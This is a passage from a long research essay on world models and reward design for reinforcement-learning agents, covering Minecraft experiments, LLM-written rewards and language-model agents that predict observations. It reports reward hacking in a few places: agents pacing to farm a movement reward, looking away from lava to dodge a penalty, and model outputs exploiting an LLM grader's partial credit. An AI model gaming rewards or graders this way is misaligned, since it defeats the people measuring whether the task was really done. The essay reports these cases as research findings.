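This supports Sutton's argument that reward is too small to teach an agent everything it needs to know. One of Dreamer's Minecraft images contains 12,288 numbers (64 by 64 pixels in three colours), so every step gives the network thousands of errors to learn from, while the milestones provide at most 12 rewards in 36,000 steps. However, both altered versions kept the world model and trained the actor on imagined sequences, so the test compares two ways of learning features and doesn't compare having a model with not having one. A model-free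 agent could also learn to redraw images as a side task.

### Diamonds from recordings alone

DreamerV3 found its first diamond only after many failed attempts in the game. For a doctorate, it would be more practical to learn from other people's records first and start the programme already competent. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tried this approach in Minecraft with a new version, Dreamer 4. They trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid human contractors, including their mouse and keyboard actions. The agent did not play the game itself until the researchers tested it.

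Training had three phases. First, a network learned to predict the video from past images and actions. Next, the researchers extended it to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards, using the dataset's record of events such as mining a log. Finally, the agent practised inside the video model, and training reinforced the actions that led to more predicted reward. Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes, without the single-command crafting that DreamerV3 had. The table gives the share of episodes in which each agent obtained each item.

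| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3, a model trained on images and text | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from Dreamer 4's video model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4, with practice inside the video model | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

The agents in the last two rows differ only in whether they practised in imagination. Practice raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and produced the only diamonds, seven in 1,000 episodes. If practice made no difference, the chance that all seven diamonds would go to the agent that practised would be about 1 in 128. This is fairly good evidence that practice helped, though it rests on only seven successes.

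The bigger improvement, from 0.6% to 16.9%, came earlier, when an imitating agent started from the video model instead of from scratch. This agent hadn't practised in imagination, so the improvement probably came from features it learned while predicting video. The video model also trained on all the recordings, while the agent that started from scratch saw only the relevant parts, which may explain some of the difference. Starting from Gemma 3 gave much of the same benefit without any special training to predict Minecraft. An agent can therefore gain a lot from general knowledge before it starts practising in a model.

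All of the comparison agents learned by imitation. None used model-free reinforcement learning on the recordings, so the experiment doesn't show whether such an agent could have matched Dreamer 4.

Dreamer 4 also didn't have to work out the order of the task. During the tests, it followed a fixed list of 25 instructions, beginning with mining ten logs and ending with mining diamonds. Its video model had a context of only 9.6 seconds and sometimes failed to track what the player was carrying. Hafner and colleagues say the model is far from a full copy of the game. An agent can evidently complete a 20-minute task with a model that covers only seconds if something else connects the stages, as the critic and the list did here.

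The model learned to make its predictions mostly from video alone. When Hafner and colleagues kept the action labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, its predictions still achieved 85% of the gain from having all the labels on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. This is encouraging for long tasks, because records of what happened are more common than records of every action someone took. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, compares Dreamer 4's training to that of language models, which also learn from large collections of human data before reinforcement learning. It notes that, unlike in Dreamer 4, the policy and the world model in a language model are the same network.

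### Jumping ahead in imagination

An agent that practices only in imagined sequences of 15 steps learns poorly about distant goals, such as a tree across a field. In *Open-World Reinforcement Learning over Long Short-Term Imagination*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced LS-Imagine, a Dreamer-style agent that can skip ahead in these sequences. Its world model can predict either the next step or the situation after a jump. For a jump, it also predicts how many steps the jump would take and how much reward the agent would collect on the way. An imagined sequence of 15 transitions that includes one jump of 50 steps reaches 64 steps ahead.

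To train this ability, the agent needs examples of approaching a goal before it has learned to reach one. Li and colleagues simulate these examples by zooming in on part of an image, which looks roughly like walking towards it. MineCLIP, a separate network trained on Minecraft videos and text, scores how well the zoomed sequence matches an instruction such as "cut a tree". Repeating this across the image produces a map of how well each area matches the instruction. If one area stands out, the agent imagines a jump there.

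The imagined return then becomes

$$R_t = c_t\left\{G_{t+1} + \gamma^{\Delta_{t+1}}\left[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}\right]\right\},$$

where $\Delta$ is the predicted length of the jump, $G$ is the predicted reward along the way, and $v$ is the critic's estimate. The factor $c$ is 0 if the game has ended, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight goes to the imagined future and how much to the critic. The discount $\gamma$ applies once for every step the jump skips, so jumping doesn't make a distant reward look closer than it is.

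Li and colleagues tested LS-Imagine on five tasks, such as shearing a sheep and mining iron ore, with one million steps of training for each. It succeeded more often than DreamerV3 and several other Minecraft agents, with the clearest advantage where targets were widely scattered. The game gave a reward only for completing the task, but the agent also got rewards from MineCLIP and a bonus for keeping promising places near the centre of its view. Success fell when Li and colleagues removed the jumps. Removing the bonus mainly slowed early learning. Both the longer imagination and the richer reward therefore seem to have helped. (Some other Minecraft agents learn from rewards that a language model writes.)

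This is a small version of the hierarchy that LeCun proposed. But the jumps depend on seeing a target and moving towards it, which an agent can't do with a goal like defending a thesis. The tasks were also shorter, taking hundreds of steps or a couple of thousand, compared with Dreamer 4's 24,000. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have validated the method only for agents that move around 3D worlds.

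### Model-free successes from 2019 to 2021

Agents without an explicit world model succeeded at long games before DreamerV3. In 2019, OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game in which two teams try to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and each agent makes roughly 20,000 decisions. OpenAI trained the agents with PPO, the model-free algorithm that came last in the Minecraft comparison.

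A reward only for winning would have been extremely sparse, so OpenAI added shaped rewards, extra points for progress such as earning gold, killing opponents and destroying towers. The agents also played mainly against copies of themselves, so their opponents were usually about as skilled as they were. Even with this help, they needed about 45,000 years of simulated play.

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is much harder to learn from its score. The player has to climb ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before earning any points. This takes on the order of 100 well-chosen actions, and a fall can end the attempt at any time. An agent that acts at random almost never gets the key.

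DeepMind's Agent57, published in 2020, dealt with this by using novelty bonuses. One bonus rewarded situations the agent hadn't yet met in the current attempt, and another rewarded situations that were rare in its whole experience. The agent could therefore be rewarded for reaching an unfamiliar ledge even though doing so earned no points. Agent57 became the first agent to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a popular Atari collection. It had no network that predicted the next image, but it judged novelty using features from a network that learned to identify which action had led from one image to another. Zhu calls this an inverse model, so the agent did learn something about the effects of its actions.

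Go-Explore, published in its final form in 2021, solved the problem by saving the game. It kept an archive of the places it had reached, restored one of them, explored from there with random actions, and added any new places to the archive. It therefore didn't have to repeat the first 100 correct actions before trying the next one. Afterwards, a network learned to imitate the best sequences so that it could play without restoring saves.

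Go-Explore didn't learn to predict the game, but it could use the game itself as a perfect simulator, an advantage people usually hope to get from a world model. A later variant used a goal-conditioned policy to return to a place instead of restoring a saved state, but it still needed an environment where the agent could start again. An agent working for years under a supervisor can't start again, because it can't restore the supervisor's patience to an earlier level.

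DeepMind's MuZero, published in *Nature* in 2020, planned with an explicit learned model at every move, yet it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Its model learned to predict rewards, values and the policy's choices, but not images. Until the agent reaches the key, every reward is zero, so a model that always predicts zero reward and zero value is perfectly accurate, but planning with it can't show that one action is better than another.

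Dreamer's model can learn a lot before the agent scores any points, because it is also trained to predict images. In the preprint's results, DreamerV3 scored 1,852 on Montezuma's Revenge and zero on Pitfall, another Atari game with rare rewards. The human scores were 4,753 and 6,464. Predicting images well doesn't by itself make an agent look for the key. The actor is trained to maximize predicted reward, and apart from some pressure to keep its choices varied, nothing in its training favors a new room over a familiar one.

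| Agent and game | Explicit world model? | Help with rare rewards | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | No | Shaped rewards | About 45,000 years of play | Beat the world champions |
| Agent57, Montezuma's Revenge | No | Novelty bonuses | Tens of billions of frames | About 9,350 points |
| Go-Explore, Montezuma's Revenge | No | Return to saved states | Tens of billions of frames | Over 40,000 points |
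| MuZero, Montezuma's Revenge | Yes | None | About 20 billion frames | 0 points |
| DreamerV3, Montezuma's Revenge | Yes | None | 200 million frames | 1,852 points |

On Montezuma's Revenge, how the agent explored mattered more than whether it had a model. The agents trained on very different amounts of experience, so their scores don't measure how much each method helped. Novelty bonuses can be combined with world models, and an agent with both might do better than any of those tested.

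### One goal and no reward

All of these agents received some reward. In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024), Grace Liu, Michael Tang and Benjamin Eysenbach trained an agent that received none, even when it succeeded. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to move a green block into the left bin. The agent received a single observation of the block in the bin. It had no demonstrations, no intermediate goals and no hand-designed measure of distance from the goal.

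The agent nevertheless learned increasingly complex skills, first moving its hand, then pushing the block, and then closing its gripper and picking the block up. These skills appeared long before it first put the block in the right place, and it explored less once it could do so reliably. Liu and colleagues write that the method "seems like it should be terrible at exploration" and that they lack a clear theory of why it works.

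The agent learned by contrastive reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach had developed earlier with other colleagues. After an attempt, the algorithm picks a moment with state $s$ and action $a$, and pairs it with a state that came later in the same attempt. It also pairs the moment with states drawn from the agent's experience in general. A critic learns to tell the real futures from the unrelated states. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the critic's score for a possible goal $g$ approaches

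$$f(s,a,g) = \log \frac{d(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)},$$

up to a constant in some versions. Here $d(g \mid s,a)$ is the chance of finding the agent in $g$ at a randomly chosen later time, with earlier times more likely, and $p(g)$ is how common $g$ is overall. Suppose the block is in the air in 6% of the later states that follow closing the gripper, and in 2% of all states. The ratio is 3 and the score is about 1.1. If opening the gripper leads to the same state only 1% of the time, its score is about −0.7. An agent that wants the block in the air will close the gripper.

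The critic learns from every state the agent reaches as if it had been a goal, so it has a training signal before the first success. An attempt that only pushes the block is still an example of how to push it. The user supplies only one goal, but training on many makes the method closer to the many-goals setting of the theorem by Richens and colleagues than the paper's title suggests.

The critic also predicts what follows an action, which is the main reason to consider it a kind of world model. In a small environment where the agent sees the full state, the connection is exact. Let $\gamma$ control how quickly later times become less likely. Then

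$$d(g \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(g \mid s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,d(g \mid s'),$$

where $p$ with a condition is the transition function and $d(g \mid s')$ averages over the actions the policy takes in $s'$. The first term covers the next step and the second covers everything later. For each state and action, there is one such equation for every possible $g$, and the unknowns are the probabilities of each next state. The equations always have exactly one solution. Someone who knew the policy, the overall frequencies and a perfect critic for every state and action could therefore calculate the whole transition function.

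In practice, the critic is a much less convenient model than Dreamer's. It can score a proposed future but can't generate one step by step. Its predictions depend on the agent's current policy, so they become outdated when the policy changes, while the transition function stays the same. The calculation is also fragile, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ it can magnify a small error in the critic about 200 times.

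The critic is also a value function for many goals at once. It counts as an "explicit world model" in the broadest sense, because it is a separate learned component that predicts the consequences of actions and helps train the policy. Most researchers would still call the agent model-free, because nothing in it predicts the next state. The experiment shows that an agent can do without reward and imagined sequences, but not that it can do without learning to predict.

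The critic's estimate for the final goal is also hard to explain. Before the first success, the agent has never seen the block in the left bin except in the observation it received, so the critic's estimate for that state has to come from similar states, such as the block being near the bin. This probably works well when it is easy to get between states that look similar. It wouldn't help with the dark combination lock, where a sequence with 19 correct actions looks the same as one with none. It might also mislead a doctoral agent, since a bad thesis can look a lot like a good one.

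### Data, compute and reward

OpenAI's VPT agent is the clearest counterexample to strict necessity, because it shows that finding a diamond in Minecraft doesn't require an explicit world model. VPT learned by imitation and then by model-free reinforcement learning, with no component that predicted what would follow an action, and it obtained both diamonds and diamond pickaxes. It may still have learned an implicit model, since researchers have found planning inside model-free agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

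According to Hafner and colleagues, VPT first learned to imitate 270,000 hours of web video, then needed 194,000 hours of its own play, about 140 times as much as DreamerV3. It trained on 720 graphics processors for nine days, while DreamerV3 used one for the same length of time. The world model can't be credited with the whole difference, because VPT used an ordinary mouse and keyboard, while DreamerV3 had the crafting commands and the list of possessions. On the other hand, VPT started from human examples, which DreamerV3 didn't have.

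The most likely benefit of a world model is that the agent needs less experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that model-based methods do best where interaction with the environment is scarce or expensive. Dreamer's results in DMLab, a set of 30 tasks in 3D spaces, also suggest this benefit. Dreamer did better after 100 million steps than two model-free agents did after a billion, though Hafner and colleagues note that those agents were not designed to learn from little data.

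Reward design can have an even larger effect. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) compares agents with and without shaped rewards on small grid puzzles that involve tasks such as finding a key and opening a door. A language model wrote the shaped rewards and revised them during the experiment. They raised the success rate by 95 percentage points on one puzzle, 75 on another and 24 on a third. Training longer without them barely helped, and on the first puzzle the agent with shaped rewards still led by 93 points. If one agent in a comparison has both a world model and better rewards, the rewards could easily account for its advantage.

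A fairer test adds a world model to an existing learner and changes as little else as possible. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a test with two model-free algorithms, TD3+BC and IQL. Both learn from fixed datasets, and the tasks are mazes with sparse rewards. The test adds a diffusion world model, which generates predicted futures by gradually removing noise. The table gives the average scores.

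| Maze | TD3+BC | TD3+BC with model | IQL | IQL with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Medium | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Large | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Small, with a simulated four-legged robot | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The average score was higher with the model in all eight comparisons, but the results varied widely. The score of 0.57 has a margin of ±0.50, while the score of 0.28 in the large maze has a margin of ±0.13. For IQL with the four-legged robot, the model made almost no difference. The results are reasonably good evidence that a model helps these two algorithms in simple mazes, but weak evidence of how much it helps.

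Even with perfect controls, this test couldn't rule out that some model-free method would do as well, perhaps one with better exploration or a critic like the contrastive one. For tasks as long as Minecraft's, the most useful comparison still missing is between Dreamer 4 and a model-free learner given the same recordings, rewards, starting network and computing time.

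## Experiments in which language supplies the goal, the reward or the predictions

When a Minecraft agent finds a diamond, the game's software can detect it and award a point. Most instructions in words come without such software, so something else has to judge whether the agent's situation satisfies a sentence like "find a tree" before that sentence can be used to train an agent. In the notation $r_g(s,a)$, the sentence supplies the goal $g$ and the judge supplies the reward $r$.

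### Turning a sentence into a reward

The registrar at the doctoral agent's university can say with near certainty whether the agent has completed the programme, but only after four years. Someone could judge every day whether the thesis is going well, but those judgements would often be wrong. Rewards based on language usually provide earlier but less accurate feedback.

Small error rates matter a lot when success is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and its judge approves every success but also 1% of failures. The judge will then approve about ten failures for each success, so about ten of every eleven rewards reinforce the wrong behaviour. Training makes the problem worse, because the agent learns to produce the failures that the judge approves.

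A language model can write the judge as a program. For "find a tree", the program might reward the agent whenever its distance to the nearest tree falls. Programs run quickly and people can read them. But a program can use only the quantities that the environment reports, and the agent may find a way to raise its score without doing the task. For example, if a program rewarded the doctoral agent for each new page of its thesis, the agent could raise its score by padding the thesis.

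Alternatively, a network can score how well each situation matches the sentence. MineCLIP, which supplied LS-Imagine's rewards, compares images from the game with text. This works only when better situations look different from worse ones, and most tunnels in Minecraft look alike. A language model can also score situations, but agents can learn to produce answers that it wrongly accepts.

A language model can also propose sub-goals, and the agent earns a reward for achieving each one. Some of these sub-goals may be impossible or irrelevant, and the agent may keep repeating an easy one. The system still needs a way to detect when the agent has achieved a sub-goal.

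### Reward programs for Minecraft

In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of reward programs using GPT-4, a language model from 2023. GPT-4 wrote the reward program, checked it for mistakes, and read records of the trained agent's failures to suggest improvements. The agent trained again after each revision.

GPT-4 chose only the signs of two quantities, and the reward at each step was

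$$R = \text{sgn}(\text{sparse}) + 0.1\,\text{sgn}(\text{dense}).$$

The sparse part of the reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a disaster such as death. The dense part rewarded or penalized behaviour along the way. Li and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so an agent earning 0.1 at every step would collect a discounted total of 10, ten times the reward for success. A badly chosen dense reward could therefore easily distract the agent from the goal.

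In the search for diamonds, for example, GPT-4 first rewarded movement, and the agent walked back and forth to collect the reward. GPT-4 then rewarded only visits to new places. The agent kept dying in lava, so GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view, and the agent learned to stare up or down, where it couldn't see any. After GPT-4 restricted the camera angle, the agent learned to turn left or right and dig around the lava.

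The agent had learned to play by imitating about 153 hours of recordings. Li and colleagues then trained it with PPO, a model-free method, using different rewards. The table gives success rates on three tasks.

| Training | Find diamond ore, starting underground | Reach a tree on a plain | Reach a cow on a plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9% | 2.5% | 22.4% |
| Reward for success only | 0.5% | 4.3% | 12.6% |
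| Reward for curiosity | 39.3% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
| MineCLIP scores | 40.5% | 65.6% | 44.9% |
| GPT-4's reward program | 45.2% | 73.4% | 56.3% |

Training with only a reward for success nearly eliminated the agent's ability to find diamond ore. It often got stuck looking upwards, unable to break the blocks in front of it. MineCLIP helped a lot on the open plain but hardly at all underground.

GPT-4's first reward program was also harmful. Without the checks and the reports of failures, the success rate on diamond ore was 35.1%, lower than with imitation alone. The checks raised it to 40.5%, and the reports raised it to 45.2%. GPT-4's general knowledge was therefore not enough to design a good reward without feedback on what the agent did.

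On the full task, which starts on the surface with no items, the agent obtained a diamond in 36.5% of attempts in a forest, compared with 28.8% for imitation alone. On a plain, where trees are scarce, it succeeded in 28.1% of attempts, compared with 0% for imitation alone. These figures aren't comparable with Dreamer 4's 0.7%, because the agents had different training data and received different information. For example, Li and colleagues' agent could read its own coordinates.

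Like VPT, the agent had no learned model of the game's dynamics, but it received a lot of knowledge about consequences from other sources. GPT-4 supplied facts such as the danger of lava. The recordings came from GITM, an agent that combines a language-model planner with hand-written controls, and showed how to make each tool in the right order. The reinforcement learning took only 256,000 frames, or about three and a half hours of play, and would probably have taken longer without this knowledge.

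### Hints during imagined play

With a world model, an agent can earn rewards for sub-goals it reaches in imagination, before it has reached any in the game. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2025) describes DLLM, which adds this ability to DreamerV3.

Every ten or twenty steps, a captioning program describes what the agent sees and carries, and GPT-4 replies with a few goals, such as "collect wood" or "place table". Another network turns each goal into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The world model learns to predict the next image and a similar list describing what will change at each step. The agent earns a reward when a predicted change in an imagined sequence is close enough to one of the goals.

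The agent can earn the reward for a goal only once in each imagined sequence, and the reward shrinks as the goal becomes familiar. When Liu and colleagues removed either rule, the agent spent too much time on simple goals and its final performance fell. Doubling the goal rewards severely hurt performance, probably because the agent then pursued hints and neglected the game's own rewards.

In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft with 22 achievements to unlock, DLLM scored 26.4 after a million steps. DreamerV3 scored 14.5, the best model-free agent 21.8, and human experts 50.5. In Minecraft, DLLM averaged 10.0 points and DreamerV3 9.1, with the same points for milestones as in DreamerV3's own experiment. Liu and colleagues also report a gain over the best earlier method in HomeGrid, a small simulated house, but its size is uncertain because the published paper puts it at 41.8%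 and their 2024 preprint at 27.7%.

The comparison with DreamerV3 shows what language adds to an agent that already has a world model, but not whether the same hints would help as much without one. Liu and colleagues gave hints by the same procedure to ELLM, a model-free agent, and it averaged only 0.3 points in Minecraft. Ordinary model-free agents with no hints averaged between 4.1 and 7.4, so ELLM must have had some problem besides lacking a world model, and its low score is weak evidence about whether a world model helps.

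GPT-4's hints were often poor. The table shows how many were never possible in the game and how many were unsuitable when given, such as making a pickaxe without the materials.

| Game | Impossible in the game | Unsuitable at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| HomeGrid, with basic information | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| Crafter | 10.8% | 38.8% |

Incorrect hints did little harm in HomeGrid. When GPT-4 received full information about the house, about two-thirds of its hints were correct, yet the agent did about as well as one that always received correct hints. An impossible goal may do little harm because the world model rarely predicts that the agent has achieved it. The content of the hints still mattered, since performance in Crafter fell significantly when GPT-4 had to propose goals without any information about the agent's situation.

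GPT-4 suggested roughly what DLLM should do next, and the world model had to learn how to do it. DLLM's captioning network for Minecraft learned from 100,000 examples that Liu and colleagues collected while another agent, DreamerV3, played for 100 million steps. DLLM's own count of 100 million steps doesn't include that experience, so its efficiency advantage is smaller than it appears.

### Rewards from descriptions of imagined states

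DLLM still used the game's rewards, but Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, trained an agent without any. Their system, Somniloquy, extends Dreamer with a translator that turns a sequence of latent states into a sentence, such as a statement that the agent went to the red key.

If the user's request is "go to the red key", the agent imagines a sequence of actions, and the translator describes what would happen. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the first imagined state whose description contains the requested words. It can therefore practise a new request entirely in imagination.

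Barker and Leonetti tested this in a small grid world containing coloured keys, balls and boxes. The agent first moved at random for 50,000 steps while the world model and translator learned. The researchers then froze both and trained a separate policy for each of four requests. After 100 updates, every policy succeeded in all its tests in the real grid. Training with the true rewards produced the same success rate.

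Somniloquy used no large language model. Its translator learned from sentences written by a small program that had access to the grid's true state and already encoded what counted as going to the red key. Somniloquy therefore used no reward from the environment, but it still needed a reliable source of information about whether the agent had reached its goal. For a doctorate, the equivalent would be a narrator with access to every relevant fact about the university during training.

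The task also suited random exploration, because an agent wandering around a small grid will soon reach the red key, which gives the model examples of doing so. In Minecraft, a randomly wandering agent won't find a diamond, so its translator would never learn to describe finding one. Barker and Leonetti also kept the grid fixed and used only requests that the narrator's vocabulary covered.

In another experiment, Barker and Leonetti used teleporters that sent the agent to random destinations. They generated 30 imagined plans from the same starting point and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each destination. The resulting probabilities were somewhat close to the true ones. An investigator can thus estimate part of the transition function by reading the agent's predictions, without inferring it from bets. But when a description was wrong, Barker and Leonetti could not tell whether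 the error came from the world model or the translator.

### Training a language model to predict what happens next

Language models can also learn to predict the consequences of their own actions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), from researchers at Columbia University, Microsoft Research and Dartmouth College, describes one such method, RWML. It uses what an agent sees after every action, which is available even if the agent never completes the task.

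The method has four steps:

1. The language model attempts each training task several times and records what it saw, what it did and what it saw next.
2. A separate model, trained on a tenth of these records, tries to predict the rest. The researchers discard 90% of the examples it finds easy, so that training concentrates on harder ones.
3. The original language model receives the history and an action, reasons about them in words, and predicts the next observation.
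4. It gets a reward if its prediction is close enough in meaning to what actually happened, and GRPO adjusts the model to make such predictions more likely.

An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, measures the closeness. If $E$ is this list, $\hat s$ the prediction and $s$ the actual observation, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } 1-\cos(E(\hat s),E(s)) < \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

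where $\tau$ sets how close the prediction has to be. A prediction of "there's a mug on the table" can earn the reward even if the real message uses different words.

In a 30-step task, the agent gets only one success or failure but 30 observations to check against its predictions, so RWML gets the richer training signal that Sutton wanted from a transition model. But the same network learns to predict and chooses the actions, so the agent has no separate component for its world model.

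The agent also doesn't learn exact probabilities from the reward. If a supervisor accepts 70% of drafts, the agent earns the most by predicting acceptance every time. The same prediction would be best if the supervisor accepted 95%, so the reward doesn't train the agent to distinguish the two rates. RWML therefore trains something less complete than an approximation of the transition function.

The researchers tested RWML with two small language models. They used Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, which simulates chores, and Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench, where the agent uses software tools to help a simulated customer. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

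| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Predicting observations word for word | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task outcomes only | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Word-for-word prediction, then task outcomes | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| RWML, then task outcomes | 87.9% | 43.7% |

RWML raised the success rate by 19.6 percentage points on ALFWorld and 6.9 on τ²-Bench, although the agent received no feedback on whether it had completed a task. To check that the gain came from learning to predict, the researchers trained a control model on the same data but rewarded it only for using the right format. The control scored 15.1% on ALFWorld and 32.2% on τ²-Bench, barely above the untrained models.

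The trained agents also wasted fewer actions. On τ²-Bench, the share of invalid tool calls, such as calls to tools that didn't exist, fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. In ALFWorld, the share of invalid or inefficient actions fell from 59.3% to 39.5%. In one example, the trained agent correctly expected to find a knife on the countertop and finished its task within five steps.

Training on outcomes alone did far better than RWML on ALFWorld but slightly worse on τ²-Bench, where the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Using RWML before outcome training improved results over outcome training alone by 6.9 points on ALFWorld and 5.7 on τ²-Bench. The largest gain, from 79.2% to 90.1% success, was in ALFWorld settings unlike those used in training. This fits the theoretical argument that knowledge of how an environment works matters more when circumstances vary.

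This experiment doesn't show that an agent needs prediction training. An agent trained only on outcomes succeeded at 81% of the chores, and Tan and colleagues got a similar improvement on ALFWorld without prediction training, by assigning credit more finely. The agent trained on both predictions and outcomes also had an extra stage of practice, though the format-only control makes it unlikely that practice alone explains the gain.

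Prediction training can do harm. Learning to reproduce observations word for word left the ALFWorld agent almost unable to act and lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by about ten points. RWML was also sensitive to training choices with the smaller model. About 43% of that model's actions were invalid, and when the researchers kept all the easy examples, these actions dominated the training and the success rate fell to 2.9%. The rate fell to 3.6% when a large language model graded the predictions with partial credit, because it sometimes rewarded answers that exploited the grading method.

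### Learning from actions an expert didn't take

An earlier paper, *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), combines prediction with imitation. An agent that only copies experts never sees the results of other actions, so Zhang and colleagues have the agent try alternatives to the expert's actions and record what happens. In "implicit world modelling", the agent learns to predict those results. In "self-reflection", it learns from written explanations of why the expert's action was better. In both cases it also learns to copy the expert.

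*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* repeated these methods on ALFWorld. The table compares the success rates from these repeats with the original ones, first for settings like those in training and then for unfamiliar ones.

| Method | Original: familiar | Original: unfamiliar | Repeat: familiar | Repeat: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 78.1% | 64.1% | 84.9% | 77.6% |
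| With implicit world modelling | 82.8% | 70.3% | 85.6% | 78.1% |
| With self-reflection | 82.0% | 71.1% | 83.9% | 82.3% |

The original results show clear gains from both implicit world modelling, which involves predicting the results of other actions, and self-reflection. In the repeat, imitation alone did much better than in the original, and implicit world modelling added less than one point. Self-reflection still helped in unfamiliar settings. On τ²-Bench, imitation alone scored 43.7%, implicit world modelling 43.3% and self-reflection 45.0%, differences too small to mean much. How much it helps to predict consequences may therefore depend on how good the imitation already is.

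RWML followed by outcome training did slightly better than all of these on ALFWorld and about as well on τ²-Bench. It used no expert examples, which matters for long goals such as new research, where no expert record exists yet. But the method still needs an environment where the agent can practise, and both benchmarks limited tasks to 30 steps.

RLVR-World also uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to predict consequences, but it keeps the predictor separate, and another part of the system uses its predictions to plan or to evaluate policies. The predictor is an explicit world model in the usual sense. Unlike RWML, this approach requires running an additional model.

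### Sutton and Patel on predicting the next word

These experiments bear on a disagreement about what language models learn. In his interview with Sutton, Patel argued that a system could hardly imitate trillions of words of internet text without building a model of the world. Sutton replied that imitating what people say is not building a model of the world. In his view, people have such models and a language model imitates the people, so it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

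*Sutton's View* (2025) quotes an argument similar to Patel's from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who holds that predicting the next word well requires understanding the reality that produced it. For example, predicting the word that follows "I added the acid and the solution turned" in a laboratory notebook takes some knowledge of chemistry as well as of how people write.

This argument is strongest for a perfect predictor. *Quick thoughts on language models* points out that predicting text perfectly would require abilities far beyond any human's, but that current training methods may never come close to perfect prediction. An imperfect predictor could predict the notebook's text correctly by remembering similar sentences. Text is also a biased record of consequences, because people tend to write up the experiments that worked.

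Sutton also said that a language model in a conversation has no prediction of how the other person will respond. Patel answered that a model will predict what a user is likely to say next if asked. Sutton didn't count this as a real prediction, because the model won't be surprised if the user says something else, and won't change as a result. Patel thought that models do adjust within a conversation, for example by abandoning a failing approach to a mathematics problem and starting again. He also suggested that next-word prediction itself involves predicting and then adjusting to surprises. Sutton answered that the next word is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response.

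Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If a world model is a learned approximation of the transition function, a language model could have one even if it never learned anything more. Sutton also wants the agent to be able to correct its model through experience. That is a reasonable demand for a four-year project, but an agent that doesn't meet it may still be able to predict, just as a printed tide table predicts the tides even though it isn't updated.

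The two also disagree about whether language models are a good starting point. Patel argued that training on text gives a model sensible first guesses that sometimes succeed, and that the model can then learn from experience. Sutton replied that a guess is prior knowledge only if there is some truth to check it against, and that predicting text provides none. He also expects methods built on human knowledge to eventually lose to methods that learn from experience alone, which he believes has always happened in AI.

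### How far the experiments settle the dispute

Language models clearly learn something usable from text about how environments work. Only 0.5% of GPT-4's suggestions for Minecraft were impossible, compared with 10.8% for Crafter, a less familiar game with different rules. Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-4's competence at Minecraft to the large amount of text about it. The comparison is rough, since people labelled the Minecraft suggestions and a script labelled those for Crafter. But it suggests that this knowledge is less reliable where there is less text to learn from, so an agent working towards a doctorate would know a lot about universities in general but very little about its own supervisor.

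GPT-4's trouble with reward programs supports part of Sutton's case. Although it had information about lava, it didn't predict that penalizing the agent for seeing lava would teach the agent to look away. It corrected the mistake only after receiving a record of what had happened. Newer models might predict such effects better, so this is stronger evidence for the value of experience than for any fixed limit on language models.

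RWML comes closest to a direct test. It has a language model predict what its actions will do, and updates the model when the predictions are wrong. This provides the comparison with reality that Sutton said was missing, and it improves the agent's actions. So Sutton is wrong if he means that a language model can't learn to predict what will happen. Patel's idea of building experience on top of text works, at least on these benchmarks. On τ²-Bench, larger models benefited more than Qwen2.5-7B, which fits Patel's view that a better starting point makes experience more useful.

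But the size of the improvement also counts against the view that training on text is enough. If the models could already predict the results of their actions and had used those predictions, RWML would have helped much less. Before RWML, a quarter of the tool calls on τ²-Bench were invalid.

None of these experiments tests Sutton's longer-term prediction. That would require comparing a language model with an agent that learned only from experience, and giving both enough computing power. Somniloquy learned without a pretrained language model, but its grid was far simpler than ALFWorld.

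The experiments also measure only the models' behavior. Astral Codex Ten argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that we can't infer what goes on inside a system from its training task. A language model trained to predict words could contain a model of the world or a large collection of shortcuts, and either might produce a sensible hint about Minecraft.

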